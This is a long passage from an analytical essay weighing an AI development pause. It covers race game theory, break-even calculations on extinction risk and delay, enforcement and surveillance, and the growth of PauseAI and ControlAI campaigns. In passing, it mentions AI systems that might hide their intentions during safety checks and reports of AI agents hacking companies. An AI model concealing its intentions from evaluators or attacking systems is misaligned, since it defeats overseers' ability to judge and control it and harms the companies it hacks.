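To turn these odds into payoffs, suppose each developer values survival at 100 if it finishes first, 40 if its rival does, and 70 if neither rushes, and values extinction at 0. If both wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 70 = 63. A developer that continues alone gets 0.5 × 100 = 50, and one that waits while its rival continues gets 0.4 × 40 = 16. If both continue, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each gets the average of 50 and 16, or 33. The table gives A's payoff first.

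| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| A continues | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

A does better to wait if B waits and to continue if B continues. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both waiting and both continuing are stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that B will.

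With verification, A needs less confidence that B will wait. Suppose inspectors promptly catch cheating four times in five, and the honest developer then resumes work before it falls behind. Cheating while the rival waits is then worth about 36 instead of 50, and waiting while the rival cheats is worth about 30 instead of 16. A should therefore wait if it thinks B is at least 11% likely to wait.

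If developers think the danger is lower, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer puts the chance of extinction at 5% if it wins, 6% if its rival wins and 1% if both wait. Continuing alone is now worth 95, both waiting 69, both continuing 66, and waiting while the rival continues 38. Each developer does better to continue whatever the other does, although both would prefer waiting together to continuing together. Neither can rely on the other's promise to wait unless it is enforced, and inspectors would have to catch about nine in ten cheats for waiting to be the better choice.

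The danger can also be so great that no one should race. In the original table, if a close race led both developers to cut corners and raised the chance of extinction above about 77%, A would do better to wait even if B continued. Grace had made the same argument with simpler games. Her players were in a classic arms race and always built when there was no risk of doom. They did best to copy each other when the risk was 50%, and had no reason to build when doom was certain.

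So evidence about risk can partly substitute for a treaty, but only if both sides believe it. Carlsmith warns that a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will continue regardless of what others do. He also thinks assuming the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling. In 2026, the heads of several leading companies supported a slowdown, which suggests that they, at least, did not think racing was always the best choice whatever their rivals did.

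A developer with a lead can still pause alone for as long as the lead lasts. In Alexander's example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West can pause for just under two years. Recent evidence suggests a much smaller lead, closer to the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated, so a pause by one country could probably last only months. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation that Epoch AI lists for xAI's Grok 4, so a developer can build a large modern model with far less computing power than the biggest runs use.

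That might still be worthwhile if the time went into safety work that rivals also used. In one of Grace's models, AI without alignment has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities, and half of the developer's safety work also protects the rival. Under these assumptions, the developer's best choice is to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. The result depends on half of the safety work carrying over, and a rival that ignored the research would benefit much less.

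These arguments count against a one-sided pause but mostly not against a mutual one. The exception is that a mutual pause covering training but not chip production would give the country that is behind time to build chip factories and narrow the gap. Pausing chip production too would reduce both this problem and the overhang.

### Secret work

A ban on large training runs would not stop people from improving algorithms in secret. Carlsmith calculates that if the computation required for a given performance halves every 8 months, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow work on algorithms, because researchers use a lot of computing power to test new ones, but AI that does research could speed it up.

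Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries, rent computing power abroad, and care less about safety than legal ones. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic law, since a government that seriously enforces a ban usually deters most people. He worries more about secret programmes that a rival state runs or protects. Ruling those out might take surveillance that he finds much scarier than data centre inspections. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

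Belrose opposed even a successful global pause because she thought the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent worldwide tyranny. Alexander found this fear silly, since the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or they don't work. David Manheim, who supported a pause, replied that most treaties do some good and that none had yet produced a global tyranny. The historical record supports Manheim, but past arms treaties did not have to stop people from improving software. Governments can enforce a pause of a few years mainly by controlling chips, but to enforce a permanent one they would eventually have to suppress ideas as well.

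In 2026, readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed what would happen if the United States and China signed a pause and both secretly broke it. One thought the pause would still slow AI, because developers could no longer pursue large profits or refine their systems with public users. Another answered that safety researchers would have only old public models to work with while the secret programmes advanced. If so, a pact that nobody can verify might slow AI but still make it more dangerous.

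Cheating on a pause has also become harder to detect, because fewer of the recent gains in AI require one enormous training run. The possibility of secret development weakens the case for every kind of pause to some extent, and more so the longer the pause lasts.

### Pausing too early

Alexander described a "surgical" pause that would begin just before AI became dangerous. Researchers would then have the most advanced safe models to study, so each month of the pause would be more useful. Grace mentioned a similar argument, that anyone who can slow AI only by a limited amount might do better to save their "slowing budget" for later. By this standard, the open letter's six-month pause looks badly timed, because it would have ended in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was still the strongest model anyone could study.

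But someone has to recognise the right moment, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody can. The idea of a budget also fits a company's six-month lead, which can be used only once, better than it fits political support, which can grow. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* judged that the incidents of 2026 had made a pause or slowdown fairly likely. Waiting for such incidents is risky, though, because it works only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

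Carlsmith suggests "building the brakes" first. Governments could start creating the means to stop development now, and use them when evidence showed that a stop was needed. This answers much of the objection about timing, since chip registers and trained inspectors take years to set up and do little to slow progress in the meantime. The objection remains strong against a single short pause.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried instead that a brief pause might never end. Scientists and governments soon lifted some moratoria, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others became permanent bans. Barnett thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, letting AI advance suddenly because of the overhang, or require increasingly harsh international pressure.

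Heninger cited the same tendency of bans to persist as a reason to expect no overhang. A pause can't both last forever and end in a jump in capabilities, so critics who warn of both dangers need to say how likely each one is.

Ending a pause safely could be harder than starting one. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods without showing them to competitors, then approve its next model. Carlsmith points out that in a pause between the United States and China, each government would expect some of the inspectors to pass its secrets to the other, which could use them in a hidden programme. The two countries could share all their methods, but whichever was ahead would give up its advantage. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted checks or more neutral evaluators might help, though he has no complete solution. A ban with no provision for approving new systems avoids the problem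 only while it holds.

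## What a delay would cost

A pause could make AI safer and still lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, mostly of disease and old age, and advanced AI might find cures. If a pause delayed those cures by a year, people they could have saved would die in that year, though nobody could say which deaths the pause had caused.

### The break-even sum

To see how much safety a year's delay must buy, start with the assumption least favourable to a pause, that AI would have prevented every death. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the share who die in a year is:

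60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%

Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today. A year's delay therefore saves more of them than it lets die if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. Carlsmith does nearly the same calculation and thinks safety research could easily lower the risk that much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

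On these terms, each further year of delay is justified only if it reduces the risk enough. A ten-year pause would need to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points and a thirty-year pause by at least 22, so someone who puts the total risk at 5% could not justify either. Someone who puts it below 0.7% should reject even a one-year delay that eliminated the risk. Carlsmith complains that supporters of a pause sometimes talk as if it would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, however slowly the risk was falling.

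But AI would not prevent every death. If it prevented a tenth of them, the break-even figure would fall to 0.07 points. Even medicines designed by a very capable AI would need clinical trials and factories before they reached most patients. A pause on stronger models would also leave researchers free to use existing ones. Carlsmith thinks narrow systems could supply some of the benefits of superintelligence, though fewer than their advocates hope.

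The calculation also counts all deaths equally. That is reasonable if AI would end ageing, because an 85-year-old would then lose as much future as a child. If AI cured diseases but people still grew old, most of those who died during a delay would have lost far fewer years than the average victim of extinction. If a death during the delay took away 15 years of life and a death by extinction took away 40, the break-even figure would be 0.73 × 15 ÷ 40, or about 0.27 points.

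A delay would also postpone economic growth. Suppose AI would have raised world growth from 3% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would then leave the world about 6% poorer in each later year, for as long as the fast growth lasted. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) considers a two-year halt from the start of 2028, during which investors would expect development to resume in 2030 but doubt that it could return to full speed. A commenter pointed out that investors would move the money leaving AI to their next-best option. The lasting loss would come mostly from slower productivity gains. Unlike a death, much of that loss can be made up later.

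### If future generations count

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examines a much larger loss, from delaying space colonisation. It estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. The paper's figures are far larger if computers could run simulated people.

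Bostrom nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. In a future of one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, while extinction loses everything. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

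Many people don't accept that possible future people count as much as living ones, and the numbers depend on speculative technology. But even if only one future generation, as large as the present population, counts equally, extinction becomes twice as bad and the break-even figure halves to 0.37 points.

The 10-million-year figure leaves out the chance that another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation during the delay. Carlsmith puts that risk at 0.1% a year, rounding up from an estimate of about 6% a century. If safe superintelligence would remove it, each year of delay has to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to offset this danger. This figure is more useful than Bostrom's because, for humanity as a whole, the realistic harm from waiting is exposure to other dangers rather than a later start on settling space.

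| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that pays for one year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would have prevented every death; only living people count | 0.73 percentage points |
| The same, but one future generation of equal size also counts | 0.37 points |
| AI would have cured diseases but not ageing; only living people count | About 0.27 points |
| Only humanity's long-term survival counts, with other risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1 points |
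| AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths; only living people count | 0.07 points |
| Only the total number of future lives counts, with no other risks | Less than a ten-millionth of a point |

Counting future generations does not make every delay worthwhile, however. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against other threats that build up during a delay. In this model, accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish decision-makers who valued their own survival would accept more.

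### The best timing for people now alive

*Astronomical Waste* had already noted that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh speed against safety, because those people need to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) works this case out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will eventually kill them. He thinks this comparison is better than the common one to Russian roulette, which he rejects.

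His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Neither figure is much help in judging a temporary pause, since nobody has to choose between building AI now and never building it.

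Bostrom therefore goes on to ask how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his basic timing model, the best delay is:

delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the present risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A negative result means it is best to launch immediately. If the risk falls by a tenth each year (r ≈ 0.105), the best delay is zero for a present risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and about nine years for 50%.

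These results depend heavily on m₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people an average of 40 years to live. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high, and over a short delay it clearly is, since most people are decades from old age. At the actual rate of 0.73%, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to nearly 12 years. The correct answer is somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age, but it is much closer to 12 years than to eight months.

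Bostrom's more elaborate model is less sensitive to this. It assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can test the system itself and use it to help. Progress then slows as they run out of easier problems. In most cases the best policy is to pause for a few months or years when developers first have such a system. The best pause is only moderately longer even if the death rate drops to almost nothing during it, partly because later years of life count for less in the model. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model supports a pause late in development but not one now, and such a pause, like Alexander's "surgical" one, relies on somebody recognising the right moment.

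The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Some of its results do favor acceleration, with developers hurrying to reach the stage where safety research goes fastest. But Bostrom writes that the paper does not by itself support any policy. When he posted it online, he added that he had planned a second analysis, from the perspective of humanity's long-term survival, which "might never get done".

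Carlsmith calls leaving out future people a "morally glaring omission". He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. If it did, they should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but hardly anyone is. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter observed that ordinary people also want happy lives for their children and want the world not to end. One reply was that people love their parents too, which is a reason to move quickly. That seems right, but it doesn't address their wish for the world not to end.

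### Whether a pause would become permanent

If a pause became permanent, living people would lose all the benefits of superintelligence instead of a few years of them. How much this matters depends on how large those benefits are. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If superintelligence would extend life from 40 years to 1,400, a permanent halt is almost as bad for living people as extinction, and the pause isn't worth the risk. If it would extend life only to 60 years, a permanent halt is a third as bad as extinction. A 10% chance of one is then equivalent to about 3.3 points of extinction risk, so the pause is worthwhile.

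Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives one reason to expect that a moratorium would become permanent. If companies had to prove that a system was safe, and the system might be hiding its intentions, he doubts they could meet the standard within decades. Governments would then extend a temporary moratorium by default. Bostrom suggests that leaders might also keep putting off the launch. Those in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they could wait, and their successors would find their own reasons to delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about an international body with wide discretion over the timing.

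A newer version of the argument is economic. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 30 November 2026) attributes AI's progress to steady improvement in chips and a huge rise in investment. The investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, as they were that month by the troubles of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding. The essay argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

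The essay's own premises suggest a long delay more than a permanent one, though industries can stall for decades, as American nuclear power did. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $31 million after ten years, and a much smaller group of investors could restart the field. Funding also returned after the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s. The essay's argument is stronger against a pause that also stops chip production, because the price of computation might then stop falling.

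Three weeks before the essay appeared, Grace (2026) argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a pause in AI development was unlikely to become permanent. She compared people who worry that it would to someone on fire who doesn't want her to put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If superintelligence is so valuable, she argued, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. She also thought the stakes of regulating too much were tiny compared with those of regulating too little.

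Her comparison assumes that the fire is obvious, but people who think the risk is low deny this. Some supporters of a pause also don't intend it to end. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a global pause that would last for decades, and says its supporters might take steps to "fortify" it so that it could continue indefinitely. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that people couldn't enforce such a decision. If he is right about enforcement, a permanent halt is unlikely, but a long pause may also be impossible.

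### Power and surveillance

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose feared that a global moratorium could lead to permanent tyranny, which she classed as an existential catastrophe in its own right. If she is right, that risk should be weighed against the risk of extinction. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by 5 points and raises the risk of a lasting world dictatorship by 2. The pause is worthwhile unless the dictatorship would be more than two and a half times as bad as extinction. If the pause lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 point, a dictatorship half as bad as extinction would cancel the benefit. A commenter on Holly Elmore's *Shortform* thought the danger of totalitarianism deserved serious weight because it wouldn't require an AI as drastically intelligent as one that could take over by itself.

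Carlsmith sees the danger mainly in international versions of a pause. Within a country, the body that approves a technology need not own it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and airlines and manufacturers still compete. No neutral body has comparable authority over rival states. Governments might therefore merge their AI work into a single project, or one country might use military superiority, perhaps based on AI, to restrain the rest. Either arrangement would give the same group control of the most powerful technology and the right to forbid it.

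Surveillance adds to the problem, because a government would have to watch far more than data centres to rule out secret work on algorithms. Bostrom also warns that a moratorium with an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies into the military, with less public oversight and a higher risk that someone uses it in a coup. A treaty without exemptions would reduce this risk, but it would make a permanent halt more likely by leaving no place where development could continue.

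The usual answer is that an unchecked race concentrates power too. The first company or government to build a controllable superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else without a treaty. Carlsmith notes that a pause could give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Even a government that doubted the risk of extinction might join a pause to stop a rival from seeking military supremacy. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness, and adding sunset clauses, which end an authority's powers on a set date unless governments renew them. But a sunset clause might also end the pause before AI was safe.

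A pause can also shift power between countries. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the United States pause to show China it was serious, negotiate, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that a pause could cause democracies to lose their lead.

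The objection about power is strong against an indefinite ban that polices research, and against any pause that one dominant country enforces. It is fairly weak against a pause of a few years in which rival governments inspect one another's chips, because the new powers this would create would be modest compared with those the winner of a race might hold.

### Facts, interests and consent

Some of this disagreement is about facts. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, far above MacAskill's estimate for an AI takeover. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay breaks even for people alive today if it removes about one-seventieth of that risk, but if the risk is 2%, the delay has to remove more than a third. People also disagree about how quickly safety research reduces the risk, how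 many deaths AI would prevent, and whether development would restart after a pause. Evidence could narrow these disputes, although some of it might come too late.

People who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whose interests count. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, whereas an 85-year-old's chance is perhaps 8%. If AI would abolish ageing and each cared only about their own survival, the 20-year-old should accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction, while the 85-year-old would need a cut of about 8 points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that prioritises the worst-off should move faster. Giving weight to people not yet born favours a later launch.

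The third disagreement is about who may impose a risk on everyone. Bostrom's heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but an AI company would be imposing its risk on eight billion people, most of whom it had not asked. Carlsmith thinks the law should forbid a company from taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, as regulators already require for nuclear power and commercial flight. This objection can hold even if the expected result of the gamble is good.

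Supporters of rapid development can reply that a pause is also imposed without people's consent, since a government that delays a cure does not ask the dying for permission. The two cases differ somewhat, because a dying patient can reasonably claim the right to try a dangerous drug, but not the right to give it to the neighbours. Still, neither a launch nor a pause can have everyone's consent, which is a reason for public institutions to choose between them.

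## PauseAI and lawful campaigning, from 2023

Since 2023, several groups have tried to persuade public institutions, by lawful means, to impose a pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. He had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he put his job running a software firm on hold to organise people. Five people took part in the group's first protest, held that month outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

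### What PauseAI proposes

PauseAI kept the open letter's GPT-4 threshold but dropped its six-month limit. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks every UN member state to sign a treaty that would bar anyone from training a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve large training runs and test models before release. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

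A system counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to be more capable. Having several tests makes the rule harder to evade. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just under the compute limit, but its 1.6 trillion parameters put it over the parameter limit. Developers would also need the agency's approval to train models above a much smaller size, which PauseAI suggests setting at a billion parameters. Models that small can run on a phone, so the agency would spend much of its time on harmless projects.

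The GPT-4 line has also aged badly. Applied in late 2026, it would stop developers from training models weaker than those they already sell.

PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such systems. Its "pause" could therefore be permanent, as Matthew Barnett feared. It also suggests limiting the publication of better training algorithms, and perhaps improvements in chips, in case superintelligence becomes cheap enough to train at home. This is close to Bill Joy's call to relinquish knowledge, except that PauseAI specifies which knowledge.

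### Money and rules of conduct

PauseAI is small. It registered as a Dutch foundation in February 2024, and by mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 people a month applying to volunteer. It had run on less than $600,000 since 2023. In June 2026 it warned that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to keep its core staff. By then Meindertsma had moved to the board, and Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French group, was running the organisation.

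PauseAI US is a separate legal entity, its director, Holly Elmore, explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on the welfare of wild animals. The group's 2025 budget on Manifund, a site where charities raise money, set aside $260,000 a year for salaries and at most $15,000 for specific events. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a grant of $200,000, which would cover about three-quarters of those salaries. The institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, is also PauseAI's largest funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

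Both organisations forbid violence. PauseAI makes members sign a code of conduct and can withdraw a national group's right to use its name. Elmore also rules out breaking the law. She told Goldman that she had "kicked out" two men for wanting to do so, and they went on to found Stop AI.

These rules came under scrutiny in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The 20-year-old accused of the attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such attacks on the existence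 of groups that want regulation or a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed extremism. A code of conduct can't settle this dispute, because it governs what members do and has little effect on how strangers interpret public warnings.

### From five protesters to a thousand

The first demonstration by PauseAI's British group, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, was even smaller than the Brussels protest. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and the organiser turned up. That November, PauseAI protested outside the Bletchley Park summit. Meindertsma called the declaration signed there a small first step and asked for binding treaties, citing those that protect the ozone layer and ban blinding laser weapons. On 13 May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul, PauseAI held protests in thirteen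 countries.

The protests drew noticeable crowds only in 2026. About 300 people marched in London in February, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. In March, campaigners in San Francisco held a protest called Stop the AI Race. In April, PauseAI US demonstrated on Capitol Hill and met members of Congress, though Elmore ended up answering questions about the attack on Altman instead.

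In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to Foot. The sign-ups followed reports of AI agents hacking companies and a much-publicised warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. On 20 October, a coalition held a nationwide "Freeze AI Now" protest in the United States, including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026).

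PauseAI's largest rally so far took place on 21 November 2026. About 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, led hundreds of people along the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

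Turnout has grown, but a thousand people is still a small crowd for London, where marches over Gaza have drawn more than 300,000. Most of the people who signed up in September did not come.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, contacts legislators without an introduction, explains the risk of extinction in a meeting, and asks them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the aim as creating "common knowledge". A politician who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking odd, but a list of colleagues who have already spoken makes it safer to join them.

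By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives these figures and compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. Those who agreed to meet were probably more open to the message than those who didn't.

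The comparison ranks ControlAI among the fastest campaigns in recent British politics. Its authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they disclose, and the ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 of the signatories were MPs. Counting MPs alone gives a less flattering result:

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs and time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
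|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 in 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 in 5½ years | About 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A motion for a climate change law | 412 in 3½ years | About 118 | 10–20 |

The 16-month period may be too short, which would overstate ControlAI's rate. lgonza counts from December 2024, but ControlAI dates its first briefings to September. However, ControlAI's message was much less familiar. The other campaigns took up causes that most MPs already recognised, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. About 35 MPs a year is not a record, but it is a respectable rate in those circumstances.

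The statement the politicians signed describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation, which the government had already promised. It doesn't mention a pause, so a supporter could easily vote against a moratorium. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

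*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work for two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and a series of hearings in Canada's Parliament. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries. It also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Such bills rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

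ControlAI has little access to British ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

### The Team Human pledge

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, helped launch a mass petition in October 2026. Popular video creators ask their viewers to sign a pledge calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Team Human campaign proposes on its website, *#TeamHuman*, tracking AI chips and creating a watchdog like the one for nuclear energy. Signers give their postcodes so that their signatures can go to their own representatives, and the center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

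The creators have a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, including 83 million for the engineer Mark Rober and 26 million for the science channel Kurzgesagt. Many viewers follow several of the channels, so the total counts them more than once. Even so, if one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the pledge would collect 300,000, nearly ten times as many as the 2023 open letter.

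Politicians know that a signature takes little effort. In 2023 and 2024, Greenpeace volunteers collected about 224,000 pledges from British voters to consider the climate at the election, but the campaign produced only about 10,000 emails to candidates. Pledges are probably most useful as a list of people whom campaigners can later ask to do something harder.

### Public pressure or insider influence

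Elmore's quarrel is with effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then dismissed the idea of a pause because the protests were small. She thinks Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, refused to consider a pause in 2023 because refusing served Anthropic's interests. Another explanation is that many effective altruists thought a pause would do harm, as several argued that September. But her complaint about turnout is fair, since people who decline to join a protest can't treat its size as independent evidence against a pause.

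PauseAI argues that briefing politicians fails without public pressure. In February 2026 it held a conference at the European Parliament, where the Green politician Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to provide that support to make it easier for politicians to act on briefings.

Judging by ControlAI's own figures, meetings seem to win over politicians more efficiently than emails. Its British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated 5 to 10 signatories, or at most one per thousand emails. Its advisers needed only about two meetings for each new supporter. But signing a statement is easier than changing the law, and the two campaigns in the table that did most to change the law both relied on the public. Friends of the Earth got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs before Parliament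 passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, and the People's Pledge used local referendums to press for the national vote on EU membership.

Research on other causes suggests that protest can change votes. The economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues studied the Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, which let the economists separate the effect of a large rally from the local opinion that might have produced it. Places with good weather later had stronger local movements and more Republican votes in 2010, with well over one extra vote for each extra protester. But unlike campaigners for a pause, the Tea Party had a major party to vote for and turned out hundreds of thousands of people in a day.

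The political scientist Omar Wasow compared peaceful and violent protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by between 1.6% and 2.5%. Violent protests in 1968 probably caused a shift of between 1.5% and 7.9% among white voters towards the Republicans. These findings support PauseAI's ban on violence, but they don't show whether peaceful lawbreaking does harm, since many civil rights protesters broke the law peacefully.

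A British study suggests such lawbreaking can even help moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study can't prove that one change caused the other. If greater awareness of the radical group did increase support for the moderate one, PauseAI might benefit from the disruptive protests it refuses to join.

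For AI itself, the best evidence is the surge of September 2026, and it is mixed. News about AI agents and extinction moved people after three years of protests had attracted few. But PauseAI had long argued that a movement must exist before such a moment, and the British group already existed for people to join.

### Extinction alone or a wider alliance

PauseAI's British group campaigns on one issue. Manifund's *Core funding for PauseAI UK* describes the group's name as a safeguard, because it makes the demand harder to weaken when allies or funders want a milder one. The group also avoids party politics, which matters if a treaty has to survive changes of government.

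Other campaigners want large numbers of supporters. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners in the October protest, including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. Pull The Plug, which co-organised the December march in London, campaigns about surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environmental damage from data centres. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation but doesn't mention extinction.

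Such alliances bring in people who might never respond to talk of superintelligence, but their members could settle for much less than a pause. A union that wins protection for its members' jobs, or a town that keeps out a data centre, may have no further reason to march, even if the developer trains the same model elsewhere. In the United States, many of the October partners also lean left, which could make a pause look partisan, though a wide alliance doesn't have to be. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of PauseAI and ControlAI alongside Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

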